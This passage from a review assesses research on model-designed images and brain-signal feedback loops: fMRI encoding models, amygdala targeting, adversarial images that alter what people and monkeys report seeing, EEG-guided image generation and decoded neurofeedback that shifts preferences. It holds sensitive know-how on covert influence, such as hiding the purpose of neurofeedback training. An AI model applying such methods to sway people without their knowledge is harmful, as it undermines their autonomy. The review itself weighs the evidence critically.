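An image designed for one person's brain might work better than one designed for the average brain. To test this, Gu and colleagues used the first scans of their six volunteers to build a personal encoding model for each. They then scanned the volunteers again while showing them images designed for their own face area, for other volunteers' face areas, and for the group.

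Personal artificial images did no better than group ones in the targeted face area, where the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. They did, however, produce stronger responses in two face areas further forward in the brain, which handle later stages of face processing. The researchers made 25 comparisons and did not correct the results for that number, so one or two could be due to chance. Personally selected photographs did no better than the group's photographs in any face area, and did worse in one.

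Chen and colleagues took personalisation further, but only on a computer. For each of the eight people whose recordings had trained the models, they started from the same 1,000 photographs and optimised each one separately for six visual areas. The best images for one person resembled each other more than they resembled the best images for someone else. For example, two people's face areas yielded images with young children, while another's yielded groups of adults. These differences partly matched differences in each person's highest-scoring real photographs, most clearly in the face area. A separate encoding model for each person supported the predictions, but no one in this part of the study was scanned again while viewing the images.

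For now, an advertiser would gain little from a customer's brain scan. Researchers have directly compared designs based on a person's own brain with designs based on other people's brains for only one target region, and the two worked about equally well.

### The amygdala

Most of these experiments target visual areas, which respond to almost any picture. The amygdala is more relevant to influence because of its role in emotion, but its activity is harder to predict. In *Disentangling Human Amygdala Activity with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel (2024) trained encoding models on fMRI recordings of people watching films. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was about 0.05, which was reliably above chance but corresponds to only about 0.25% of the variance.

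When Jang and Kragel gave their models standard collections of emotional photographs, the predicted activity was related to how pleasant or unpleasant people had rated each picture, but not to how stirred up it made them feel. They also generated images to activate the amygdala and its subregions, but tested these images only on the models.

Chen and colleagues showed people images designed to change the amygdala's response. They began with 65 photographs that their models predicted would produce almost no change in the amygdala, and optimised two versions of each, one to raise the response and one to lower it. For comparison, they chose the 65 real photographs with the highest predicted response and the 65 with the lowest. Six new people saw every image twice.

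The amygdala responded more strongly to the images designed to raise its response than to the neutral photographs they came from, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Its response to the images designed to lower it was weaker on average than to the neutral photographs, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.088$). Across all five sets, the set an image belonged to explained about a third of the variation in response between images, as calculated from the study's reported test statistic. That is a substantial effect, but each image's response was averaged over six people and two viewings, and a single response from one person would be much noisier.

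Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the designed images and the best real photographs, either in raising the response or in lowering it. Only the real photographs lowered it significantly. A service with a large picture library would have gained nothing from the image generator.

The amygdala response is also a limited guide for advertisers. Images that raised it mostly showed faces with strong expressions, including smiles and open mouths, while those that lowered it showed buildings and vehicles without people. Someone who used the amygdala score to frighten viewers could end up showing them happy faces. The designed images that raised the response also had side effects. Compared with the top photographs, they produced different activity in 78 of 378 brain regions, including higher activity in parts of the frontal lobe.

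### Why the predicted gain shrinks

A search always returns the stimulus that the model likes best, and that stimulus probably owes some of its score to luck. That is why, in the earlier example, the best of a thousand clips had a predicted gain of 3.2 standard deviations but an average real gain of only 1.3. In general, the expected real gain is

$$E[\text{real gain}] = r \times E[\text{predicted gain}]$$

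where $r$ is the correlation between predicted and real responses, and both gains are in standard deviations of their own distributions. In the earlier example, where $r$ was 0.4, there is also about an 8% chance that the winning clip is actually below average. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates, and for a correlation of 0.05, like that of Jang and Kragel's amygdala models.

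| Candidates | Predicted gain of the best | Expected real gain, $r = 0.4$ | Expected real gain, $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.24 |

When the correlation $r$ is 0.4, searching a million clips instead of a thousand adds only 0.6 standard deviations to the real gain. Doubling $r$ to 0.8 while still searching a thousand clips would add 1.3. A service would therefore usually do better to improve its encoding model than to generate more candidates.

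The calculation assumes that predicted and real responses both follow a bell curve, and that the relationship between them is a straight line even for extreme scores. It also assumes that the candidates are independent of one another, so a thousand near-copies of one clip would not count as a thousand candidates. Finally, it assumes that $r$ is the correlation for stimuli like those in the search. If $r$ comes from noisy recordings, the real gain is also in units of those recordings, and it would look larger relative to the brain's true response.

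The assumption that $r$ still applies is least secure for designed stimuli. Gradient ascent and evolutionary search select whatever raises the score, and they can exploit mistakes in the model that no ordinary photograph would expose. The word lists that failed to suppress the language network are one example. But because these searches can create new stimuli, they could also find one that produces a stronger real response than any photograph does.

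Encoding models often predict brain responses poorly when the material differs from what they were trained on. Ruolin Wang and colleagues tested 126 models of areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, according to their abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026). Models trained on large collections of photographs transferred better than those trained on small ones, but they did not predict responses to artificial images or videos. This is a reason for caution about NEvo, although its encoding model was trained on videos and may do better. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* helps researchers check for this problem. It provides eight people's brain responses to 284 artificial images, and many of these models were trained on the same people's responses to photographs.

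### How much is new

A sceptic could say that these searches mostly rediscover what neuroscientists already knew, such as that face areas respond to faces and the language network responds to odd sentences. Advertisers can already use faces without a brain scanner.

Much of the evidence fits this view. When Tang, Salehi and colleagues tested NEvo on well-known regions, they limited the menus to properties relevant to each region, so the search for a face area was already choosing among options suited to it. However, they removed this limit for a less familiar pathway, and the search still progressed from textures to moving bodies to people interacting. For sentences, volunteers' ratings of how common each ordinary sentence seemed had a correlation of −0.41 with the language network's response, while the encoding model's predictions for the same sentences had a correlation of 0.30 with new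 people's responses. This comparison favours the ratings, because the researchers compared them with an average over ten people's scans and the predictions with an average over only three. Even so, someone could have chosen many of the drive sentences by asking readers which ones sounded strange.

The direct comparisons between designed images and photographs are mixed.

| Study | Brain area | People | Result |
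|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Face and body areas | 6 | No significant difference |
| Gu and colleagues | Word area | 6 | Photographs stronger |
| Gu and colleagues | Face area near the front of the temporal lobe | 6 | Designed images stronger |
| Chen and colleagues | Amygdala | 6 | No significant difference |
| Henderson and colleagues | Several category-selective areas | 12 | Designed images gave greater selectivity |

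In the studies by Gu and by Chen, an encoding model also picked the photographs, from tens of thousands. That made them a tougher comparison than photographs chosen by a person, so the generated images did well to match them. But because the photographs did equally well, the useful part of the method may be the scoring, which can sort an existing library as easily as it can guide a generator.

Henderson and colleagues' results are the best answer to the sceptic. Their images showed the right kind of object but also exaggerated certain simple visual properties, and they could drive one face area more than another. Knowing that an area responds to faces would not be enough to design such images.

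Other work suggests that category-selective areas also have finer preferences. Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, found that face, body and scene areas each encode several properties, including distinctions within their preferred category, and that different people share these patterns. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from scratch on unlabeled images and the brain activity they evoked. Parts of the networks learned to detect faces or words, and this mostly persisted when the training images contained none of the preferred category. The areas may therefore respond to visual features that also occur in other objects, which would give a designer ways to activate a face area without showing a face.

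None of these experiments compared a designed stimulus with one that a photographer or copywriter had made for the same purpose, and none targeted a reward area. The best-supported results are in visual areas. A stronger response there could mean only that the picture contains more of what the area detects, and it doesn't establish that the person sees anything differently.

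## Model-designed images that change what people and monkeys see

To test whether a designed image changes perception, researchers usually ask people to categorize what they see. Volunteers look at a picture that software has altered slightly and choose whether it shows a dog, a crab or something else. If their answers shift towards a category the designer picked in advance, the alteration has changed what they see, or at least what they report. Some of the largest effects come from a study that used no brain recordings.

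### Small changes to a photograph

Software can alter a photograph so slightly that people hardly notice, yet an image-recognition network that had labelled it correctly will confidently label it as something else. Researchers call these altered photographs adversarial images. Adversarial training reduces this weakness. Developers generate adversarial images while the network is learning and train it to keep giving the right label. A network trained this way is called robust.

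Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that alterations designed with robust networks also change what people report. They began with photographs from nine categories of animal. For each photograph $x$, software searched for the alteration $\delta$ that would make the network most confident in a chosen wrong category $y$, within a limit $\epsilon$ on its size. In general form, the search is

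$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \log p(y \mid x+\delta)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the category, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The main results used a limit of 30. Each picture has 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). If the values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in this work, an evenly spread alteration would move each one by $30/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 8% of the full range. That is well below the typical difference between two photographs, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will notice.

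Online volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories. When the software only pushed the network away from the right answer, people's choices failed to match the original photograph about 90% of the time. When it aimed for a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, had no measurable effect, and neither did targeted alterations designed with an ordinary network.

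The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target 55% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds had little effect on how often the alterations disrupted people's answers. People who looked at a picture for longer than that might answer differently.

The networks had learned only from labelled photographs, and Gaziv and colleagues used neither brain recordings nor people's answers to design the alterations, so brain data is not necessary for changing what people report seeing. It did play an indirect part. The researchers chose robust networks partly because of earlier evidence that these networks resemble the monkey visual system. Brain data may also help to build robust networks, although adversarial training does not require it. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026)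 reports that training a network to match human brain responses makes it harder to fool, with larger gains from later stages of the visual system.

### Where networks and people disagree

A network can guide people towards a category even if it doesn't categorize images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four robust networks two at a time, generating 1,008 images on which the two networks confidently disagreed. One network might label an image a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

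Each network matched people's choices between 49% and 51% of the time. The four had to average 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks, but a single network could have matched people nearly every time. The majority answer of other viewers, by contrast, predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to design the images. These matched individual people 67% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81% of the time.

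The two studies are compatible. Gaziv and colleagues kept their images close to a real photograph, whereas Reznik and colleagues generated images that did not have to resemble one. A designer who moves far from real photographs and relies on one network's confidence could easily produce an image that people interpret differently from the network.

The evidence on adversarial images designed with ordinary networks is less consistent. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that people agreed only weakly with the networks, and that agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the answer choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported that such images do influence people. Both could be right if the influence is a slight bias,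 too weak to make anyone mistake an elephant for a clock.

### Images designed from monkey neurons

In *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues fitted a model to recordings from 22 face-selective neurons in one macaque. They then altered photographs of human faces until the model predicted the response those neurons give to monkey faces.

Two other macaques had learned to sort human faces from monkey faces on a touchscreen, with error rates of 5% and 6%. They classified the most heavily altered human faces as monkeys 56% and 46% of the time. People, who had a full second to look, made the same mistake 24% of the time, compared with 3% for unaltered faces. Alterations made by an ordinary network, by hand, by blending in a monkey face or by adding random noise misled people only 2% to 6% of the time, so the neural recordings seemed to give a clear advantage.

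A later revision, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, makes the advantage look narrower. With larger alterations, the neuron-based method made people classify 64% of human faces as monkeys, more than any alternative. But blending in a real image of the target worked best for turning monkey faces into human ones (77% success) and random patterns into faces (94%). Models fitted to the neurons' responses to ordinary images also poorly predicted the neurons' responses to altered images.

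The recordings therefore helped most in one of three tasks. Neither version of the paper compared the neuron-based method with alterations designed using a robust network, so the recordings might add nothing for someone who already has such a network.

| Study | What the model learned from | Typical pixel change | How often people chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | Labelled photographs | 8% of the range | 60%, from nine options |
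| Yuan and colleagues, first version | Photographs and 22 monkey neurons | 4% | 24%, from two options |
| Yuan and colleagues, revised version | Photographs and 22 monkey neurons | 11% | 64%, from two options |

The two rows for Yuan and colleagues cover human faces altered to look like monkeys. The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable, because a human face looks more like a monkey's than a dog looks like a crab.

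One macaque also learned to resist the alterations. The researchers rewarded it for a month for giving altered faces their original labels, and its error rate on new altered human faces fell from 48% to 10%. People might learn to resist in the same way, but they would have nobody to correct their mistakes while scrolling through a feed.

### Steering a chosen pattern of activity

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, studied how precisely an altered image can change the activity of neurons. They worked with three macaques that had electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Each experiment used about ten recording sites, most of which picked up several neurons, and took two days:

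1. On the first day, the researchers recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs, each shown twice.
2. Overnight, they fitted a robust network to the recordings and used it to design alterations to new photographs, typically 50 of them.
3. On the second day, they showed the original and altered photographs, usually about 40 times each, and compared the measured changes with the predicted ones.

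With ten sites, the response to a photograph is a point in a ten-dimensional space, with one axis for each site. Altering the photograph moves the point. The experimenter chooses a direction in advance, such as "raise site 1 and leave the others alone", and represents it by an arrow of length one, $\hat{u}$. The actual movement $\Delta$ then splits into a part along the arrow, which is the intended effect, and a part at right angles to it, which is the side effect:

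$$\text{on-target} = \Delta\cdot\hat{u}, \qquad \text{off-target} = \frac{\|\Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat{u})\,\hat{u}\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

$n$ is the number of sites. Dividing by $\sqrt{n-1}$ keeps the off-target effect from looking larger just because there are more sites. Suppose there are three sites and the aim is to raise only the first. If the measured movement is (3, 0.6, −0.8), the on-target effect is 3. The remainder, (0, 0.6, −0.8), has length 1, so the off-target effect is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.7.

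Across four experiments that targeted combinations of sites, the average on-target effect was 2.7 standard deviations of the responses to ordinary photographs. About four of these standard deviations cover nearly the whole normal range. For a single photograph, the on-target effect was about 2.6 times the off-target effect. The ratio rose to 4.9 when the researchers averaged the effects over many photographs, because the off-target effects pointed in different directions and partly cancelled. In a separate experiment aimed at single sites, one site that normally fired 54 to 294 times a second averaged 514.

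The network overestimated the strength and precision of these effects, though it was fairly good at ranking which directions would be easiest. In three of the four experiments, the researchers chose eight of the ten directions because the network rated them easiest, so a direction picked at random would probably show a smaller effect than the average. The inferior temporal cortex has around 10 million neurons, and the experiments could not measure side effects beyond the recorded sites.

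Gaziv and colleagues also looked for a single alteration that would work on any photograph. The network predicted that such an alteration would have no overall effect, so they tested the monkeys only with alterations tailored to each photograph. If that prediction is right, nobody could influence viewers by laying one hidden pattern over everything on a screen.

A video service has its clips in advance, so it could compute a new alteration for every frame. But it would not know where each viewer will look, which determines the image that reaches the centre of the eye. The researchers imitated natural viewing by showing eight sections of a scene in quick succession, and the effect was nearly as strong as in the standard test (2.9 standard deviations compared with 3.2). They had chosen the sections and their order beforehand, though, whereas a service would need to track or predict a real viewer's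 eye movements.

The researchers could barely see the alterations, and they did not test whether these changed what the monkeys saw or did. The paper suggests that such alterations might one day influence areas connected to the visual system, including the amygdala, without disturbing normal perception. This is speculation, but it is close to the hidden influence that worries critics of this technology. The neural changes may also have had no effect on the monkeys' experience. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) provides separate evidence that activity in the part of the brain where these changes occurred affects behaviour. It reports shifts in monkeys' visual choices after electrical stimulation.

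### Equal prediction, unequal control

Two encoding models can predict neurons' responses equally well but differ greatly in how well they can control them. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model built on an ordinary network with one built on a robust version of the same network. Both predicted responses to ordinary photographs with similar accuracy. The researchers then used each model to alter photographs in 11 steps, from a low predicted response to a high one, and checked whether the neurons' responses rose accordingly.

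| Macaque | Robust network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The figures are average correlations between intended and measured responses at five recording sites in each animal. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) describes a larger test with five macaques and ten networks. Adversarially trained networks again gave the best control.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince et al., 2026) offers an explanation. Some image features, such as very fine texture, vary little among natural photographs. A badly wrong weight on one of these features hardly affects an encoding model's predictions, so the fitting procedure does little to correct it. But a designer who uses the model to alter an image changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the wrong weight then has a large effect.

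An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a neuron responds only to shape, with a weight of 1, but the fitted model also gives texture a weight of 2:

$$y = x_{\text{shape}}, \qquad \hat{y} = x_{\text{shape}} + 2\,x_{\text{texture}}$$

If shape has a variance of 1 across photographs, texture has a variance of 0.01, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between prediction and response is $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or about 0.98. The designer follows the weights and raises shape by one unit and texture by two. The model predicts that the response will rise by 5, but the response rises by 1.

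A high score on ordinary photographs or films is therefore weak evidence that an encoding model can design an effective stimulus, though it may be better evidence that the model can choose one. Wang and colleagues note that some models whose own images fail to drive neurons can still predict which images from other models will work. This fits the fMRI experiments in which photographs picked by an encoding model often worked as well as generated images.

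The same problem may affect models of the human brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) tested how encoding models fitted to human fMRI recordings respond to image alterations too small for people to see. Only the robust networks gave brain-like results. These were simulations, and according to the paper, the effect of such alterations on real voxels is unknown.

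### Teaching with altered images

The experiments described so far measured effects while the altered picture was on the screen or just after it disappeared. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether altered images could teach people something lasting. Volunteers learned to tell apart four species of moth, types of skin lesion, or harmless and precancerous colon tissue.

The researchers used a robust network to estimate how hard each picture would be to recognise, so that training could begin with the easier ones. They also used it to exaggerate the features that mark each category, for instance by enlarging the wing spots of one moth species, and they reduced the exaggeration as training went on. After every answer, they told volunteers the correct category.

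Volunteers trained this way took a final test with new, unaltered pictures and no feedback. Their accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than a control group's. If the control group had scored 20 points above chance, for example, these volunteers would have scored about 27 to 34 points above chance. They also finished training 20% to 23% faster. The network had learned from labelled images, again without brain recordings.

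This is the closest that model-designed images have come to changing what people believe, and the beliefs they taught were true. The same technique could perhaps teach a false rule by exaggerating a marking that has nothing to do with the species, but Talbot and colleagues did not try this. Their volunteers had also agreed to be taught and concentrated while their answers were corrected many times, which an advertiser cannot expect of an audience.

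### Seeing a different object and believing something different

A person who reports a dog in an altered photograph of a cat has not changed their mind about anything outside the picture. They can check what it shows by looking again, reading the caption or asking someone else. Anyone who wants people to see a dog can show them a photograph of one. A subtle alteration is useful mainly when the picture has to pass for the original, as with a news photograph that readers can compare with other copies.

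For political or commercial influence, it would be more useful to keep an object recognisable but change how people feel about it, for example by making a candidate's face look slightly less trustworthy or a snack slightly more appetising. Categories are much easier to study, because networks can learn them from millions of correctly labelled pictures. People can still rate faces for trustworthiness, even though there is no correct answer, and a network trained on those ratings could guide the alterations without any brain recordings. Even if the altered face did look less trustworthy, voters would weigh that impression against the candidate's party, record and whatever else they had heard.

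## Adjusting stimuli in real time from a person's brain signals

A closed-loop system can change an image when a viewer looks away or loses interest, whereas an image designed offline is finished before anyone sees it. The loop could also make up for a weak encoding model, because every new recording corrects the model's predictions for that viewer. But the signal from the viewer's sensor has to be clear enough to show which of two images worked better.

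### The closed-loop algorithm

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, describe a system that connects EEG to an image generator. It repeats four steps:

1. Show the person a few images.
2. Record the brain's response to each image and turn it into a score.
3. Use the scores to update a model of which images work.
4. Choose or generate the next images from the updated model.

The score compares the response with a target response chosen in advance. If image $u$ evokes the recording $g(u)$, software $f$ reduces the recording to a list of features, and $y^*$ is the same list for the target, then

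$$r(u) = \text{sim}\big(f(g(u)),\, y^*\big)$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists have the same pattern. The system also keeps a running score $S_t(u)$ for every image in its collection. After round $t$, it takes the set $B$ of the $k$ best images and moves their running scores towards the new measurements:

$$S'_t(u_i) = (1-\alpha)\,S_t(u_i) + \alpha\, r(u_i)$$

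All other scores stay the same. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which limits the effect of one bad recording. If an image has a running score of 0.50 and a new measurement of 0.80, its score rises only to 0.53.

The system then shares the credit with similar images:

$$S_{t+1}(u_j) = (1-\beta)\,S'_t(u_j) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i \in B} S'_t(u_i)\,q_{ij}$$

The weight $q_{ij}$ is larger when a computer-vision model rates images $i$ and $j$ as similar, and $\beta$ sets how much credit spreads. A good response to one beach scene therefore raises the scores of other beach scenes that the person has not seen. Finally, the scores become probabilities for the next round:

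$$P_{t+1}(u_j) = \frac{e^{S_{t+1}(u_j)}}{\sum_l e^{S_{t+1}(u_l)}}$$

MindPilot generates images outside its collection by blending the embeddings of successful images and giving the result to a diffusion model. Nobody can calculate a gradient through a living brain, so the system fits a second statistical model to the scores collected so far and uses that model's gradient instead.

### MindPilot in simulation and with people

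Most of the evidence for MindPilot comes from simulations. Li and colleagues trained networks on public EEG recordings from ten people to predict the response to any image, then used the networks in place of a real brain. The best network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with real EEG, close to a conservative estimate of the noise ceiling (0.39).

In one simulated test, the system started with ten random images and worked within a set of 600, generating two new images per round. Similarity between the simulated and target responses averaged 0.60 for random images, 0.74 after the first round and 0.85 at the best round. Luck probably raised the best-round figure somewhat. In a separate simulated test, images guided by simulated EEG scored 0.71 for resemblance to the target image after ten rounds, compared with 0.57 for a control generated without guidance and 0.78 for images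 guided by the target picture itself.

Simulated brain signals lack the effects of blinking and fatigue. When Li and colleagues trained and tested a decoder on simulated signals, it identified images much more accurately than one trained and tested on real EEG. The search method therefore faces far easier conditions in simulation than it would with a headset.

The system also ran on real EEG from ten volunteers. Each memorised a target image for a minute, then saw a series of images for five seconds each while wearing 59 electrodes. The EEG guided the choice of images, and the volunteers' ratings of how closely each one resembled the target rose over ten rounds. The EEG-based scores correlated with the ratings in six volunteers. The researchers excluded the other four from this analysis because of poor recordings, but did not document a numerical cut-off.

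This is evidence that EEG can steer an image generator, though the volunteers helped by holding the target in mind. The paper doesn't describe a run in which they rated randomly chosen images, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the EEG. To keep up with the live signal, the software also skipped the usual method of removing eye-movement and muscle signals, so those signals may have contributed to the scores.

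MindPilot's emotion task used self-ratings, not EEG, as feedback. Volunteers looked at each picture for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), and the system used these ratings to choose the next pictures. The mean rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. A website with a slider could run the same search. To replace the slider with EEG, the system would need a decoder for pleasant feelings, and EEG emotion decoders often do little better than chance on people they weren't trained on.

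### Frightening animals and attractive faces

*Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience* (Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2024) compared fear ratings with a bodily signal in 20 people. Participants saw AI-generated images of animals in generations of eight. After each generation, an evolutionary algorithm recombined the images that had scored best. The score was the person's own fear rating in one condition, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) in another, and random in a control condition.

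After ten generations, the images bred on ratings were clearly frightening. Over the last three generations, people rated them 1.67 points scarier than the control images on a ten-point scale. The images bred on skin conductance differed from the control images by only 0.05 points. But like the images bred on ratings, they mostly turned into insects, while the control images tended towards mammals. Breeding on skin conductance therefore seems to have produced the right kind of animal without making it scary.

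Skin conductance is not a brain recording, and EEG or fMRI might do better. Valevicius and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with fMRI decoders of fear. For now, their result is a reason for caution about treating any involuntary signal as a measure of a feeling. The search also depended heavily on a narrow set of options. The algorithm failed to settle on any category until the researchers restricted it to animals.

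EEG has worked better for attraction. In *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, a University of Helsinki study, 30 volunteers looked at hundreds of artificial portraits. Software learned which EEG responses went with the faces each person found attractive, then generated new faces to suit that person. In a double-blind test against matched control faces, the new portraits fitted the volunteers' preferences more than 80% of the time.

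The volunteers did not press any buttons, but the researchers had asked them to pay attention to the faces they found attractive. The EEG may therefore have picked up the moment when someone noticed a face that fitted the instructions, rather than attraction itself. An earlier experiment suggests that a similar method can work without the person feeling anything about the faces. In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020), people were asked to focus on categories such as old or young faces, and software generated matching faces from their EEG. Its accuracy was 83% in 31 volunteers, according to HIIT's *Novel neuroadaptive generative modelling*. Someone scrolling through a feed has no such instructions, and their EEG might not separate the faces they like from those they merely notice.

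*Brain Supervised Image Editing* (2022) compared learning from EEG with learning from labels that people assigned by hand. Thirty people looked for features such as "smiling" in artificial faces, and software used their brain responses to learn how to edit those features in new images. The edits were about as good as those learned from hand labels. That is impressive for EEG, but a company that can already collect ratings or clicks has little reason to hand out headsets. EEG would have an advantage when people cannot or will not say what they like.

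### How noise slows the search

The EEG response to a single image is small compared with the brain's other electrical activity. Suppose one image evokes a stronger response than another, and the difference is a fifth of the random variation from one viewing to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for one viewing is then 0.2. Averaging over $n$ viewings leaves the difference unchanged but divides the random variation by $\sqrt{n}$, so

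$$\text{SNR}_n = \sqrt{n} \times \text{SNR}_1$$

Reaching a ratio of 1 takes $(1/0.2)^2 = 25$ viewings of each image. Even then, software that picks the image with the higher average will be wrong about a quarter of the time, because both averages still contain noise. The table assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent between viewings, and that each viewing lasts five seconds, as in MindPilot's matching task.

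| Viewings of each image | SNR | Chance of picking the better image | Viewing time for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 56% | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 0.4 | 61% | 40 seconds |
| 25 | 1.0 | 76% | 4 minutes |
| 80 | 1.8 | 90% | 13 minutes |
| 136 | 2.3 | 95% | 23 minutes |

In the recordings behind MindPilot's simulations, participants saw each training image four times and each test image 80 times. If each image were shown 25 times, ten rounds of ten images would take about three and a half hours.

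A real loop took even longer. In *The VEP Booster*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a wearable device with seven dry electrodes to find images that strengthen the brain's response to a flickering picture. They tested five images per round, each in 30 trials, and made new images from the best two. Each round lasted 37.5 minutes, so eight rounds took five hours. By the end, the five volunteers' responses were on average 76.5% higher than to natural images.

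The effect is large for a cheap sensor, but the response was one of the easiest EEG signals to target. The visual cortex responds to a flicker at the flicker's own frequency, so the software could look for the response at a known frequency. The image generator was trained only on pictures that varied in brightness, stripes and checks. A stronger response to a flickering pattern also has no obvious connection with what someone believes or buys. The response dipped slightly after it levelled off, which Luo and colleagues attributed to tired eyes.

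Covert optimisation would be slower still, because a viewer would notice the same clip appearing 25 times. A service could reduce the repetition by sharing information between similar clips, as MindPilot does, so that 25 different beach scenes count partly as repeats of one. It could also show each clip once to 25 people, but then it would learn what works on average and lose the tailoring to one person, which was the main reason to use a sensor. A company could instead spread the repeats over months of daily headset use, provided that the wearer's tastes did not change.

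More data would not fix a biased score. If a decoder registers jaw movements as amusement, averaging will measure jaw movements precisely, and the loop will select clips during which people move their jaws.

### Rewarding a hidden brain pattern

In decoded neurofeedback, software rewards a person whenever their brain activity resembles a pattern that researchers have chosen. The person learns by trial and error to produce the pattern, without knowing what it stands for. *Computational methods in social neuroscience* gives the example of someone who learns to produce the brain pattern for seeing a spider but doesn't know that spiders are involved.

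Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021), in *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, describe the procedure. In a first session, volunteers do a simple task in an fMRI scanner, such as judging faces, and the researchers train a decoder on the recordings. A typical decoder adds up weighted voxel activity, as a neural signature does, and converts the total $s$ into a probability that the target pattern is present:

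$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + s)}}$$

Here $b$ is a constant. On later days, the volunteers spend six seconds per trial trying to change their brain activity in any way they like. The software waits for the slow blood response, calculates $p$, and shows a disc whose size depends on $p$. Volunteers earn more money for a bigger disc, up to 300 yen a trial.

The collection covers five studies with 80 participants in total, all scanned at one institute in Kyoto.

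| What the researchers tried to change | Brain area | People | Training days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for neutral faces | Cingulate cortex | 24 | 3 |
| Association between a colour and an orientation | Early visual cortex | 12 | 3 |
| Learned fear of a visual stimulus | Early visual cortex | 17 | 3 |
| Confidence in a visual judgement | Parietal and prefrontal cortex | 10 | 4 |
| Fear of particular animals | Ventral temporal cortex | 17 | 5 |

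The face study most closely resembles advertising. In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016) showed volunteers faces they had no strong feelings about, then rewarded them for producing a brain pattern associated with either liking or disliking. The volunteers came to like the faces more in the first case and less in the second. Both groups earned money for success, so the pleasure of being paid cannot explain why some came to like the faces less.

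*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* reports that training changed volunteers' confidence in their judgments of moving dots without changing their accuracy. Making people surer of a political opinion without giving them better reasons for it would be a clear case of manipulation, but confidence in political opinions may work differently from confidence about dots. The ten volunteers were also a selected group, because the researchers had dropped people whose confidence they could not decode well enough.

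Researchers have also rewarded volunteers for producing the brain pattern of something they had learned to fear. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the volunteers' physiological fear response to it then fell. This doesn't necessarily mean they felt less afraid, because the body's response and the feeling can differ, as in Valevicius and colleagues' experiment. The review also notes that training the decoder requires showing people the feared thing repeatedly, which many patients want to avoid. Cortese and colleagues describe a method called hyperalignment that avoids this by estimating a person's target pattern from other people's recordings. The same method would let someone train a pattern in a person without first showing them anything that revealed the purpose.

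These are the most direct demonstrations that a loop can change a preference or a feeling without the person knowing what is being changed. The volunteers had agreed to a neurofeedback experiment, but the same training hidden inside a game would fit Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation as hidden influence. The game would need an fMRI scanner and players willing to lie still in it on several days. Even small head movements can spoil the match between the live scan and the decoder.

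The samples are also small, and Cortese and colleagues noted in 2021 that only a few groups in the world had run such experiments. A successful replication of the face study by an independent laboratory would be stronger evidence than further studies from Kyoto.

### Neural sculpting

Researchers in the United States have since used a similar method to change how people see objects. In *Sculpting new visual categories into the human brain*, Iordan and colleagues tried to create a category that people did not already have in their minds. They showed volunteers abstract shapes, which some described as a petal or a butterfly. They divided the shapes into two groups at an arbitrary boundary without telling the volunteers about it.

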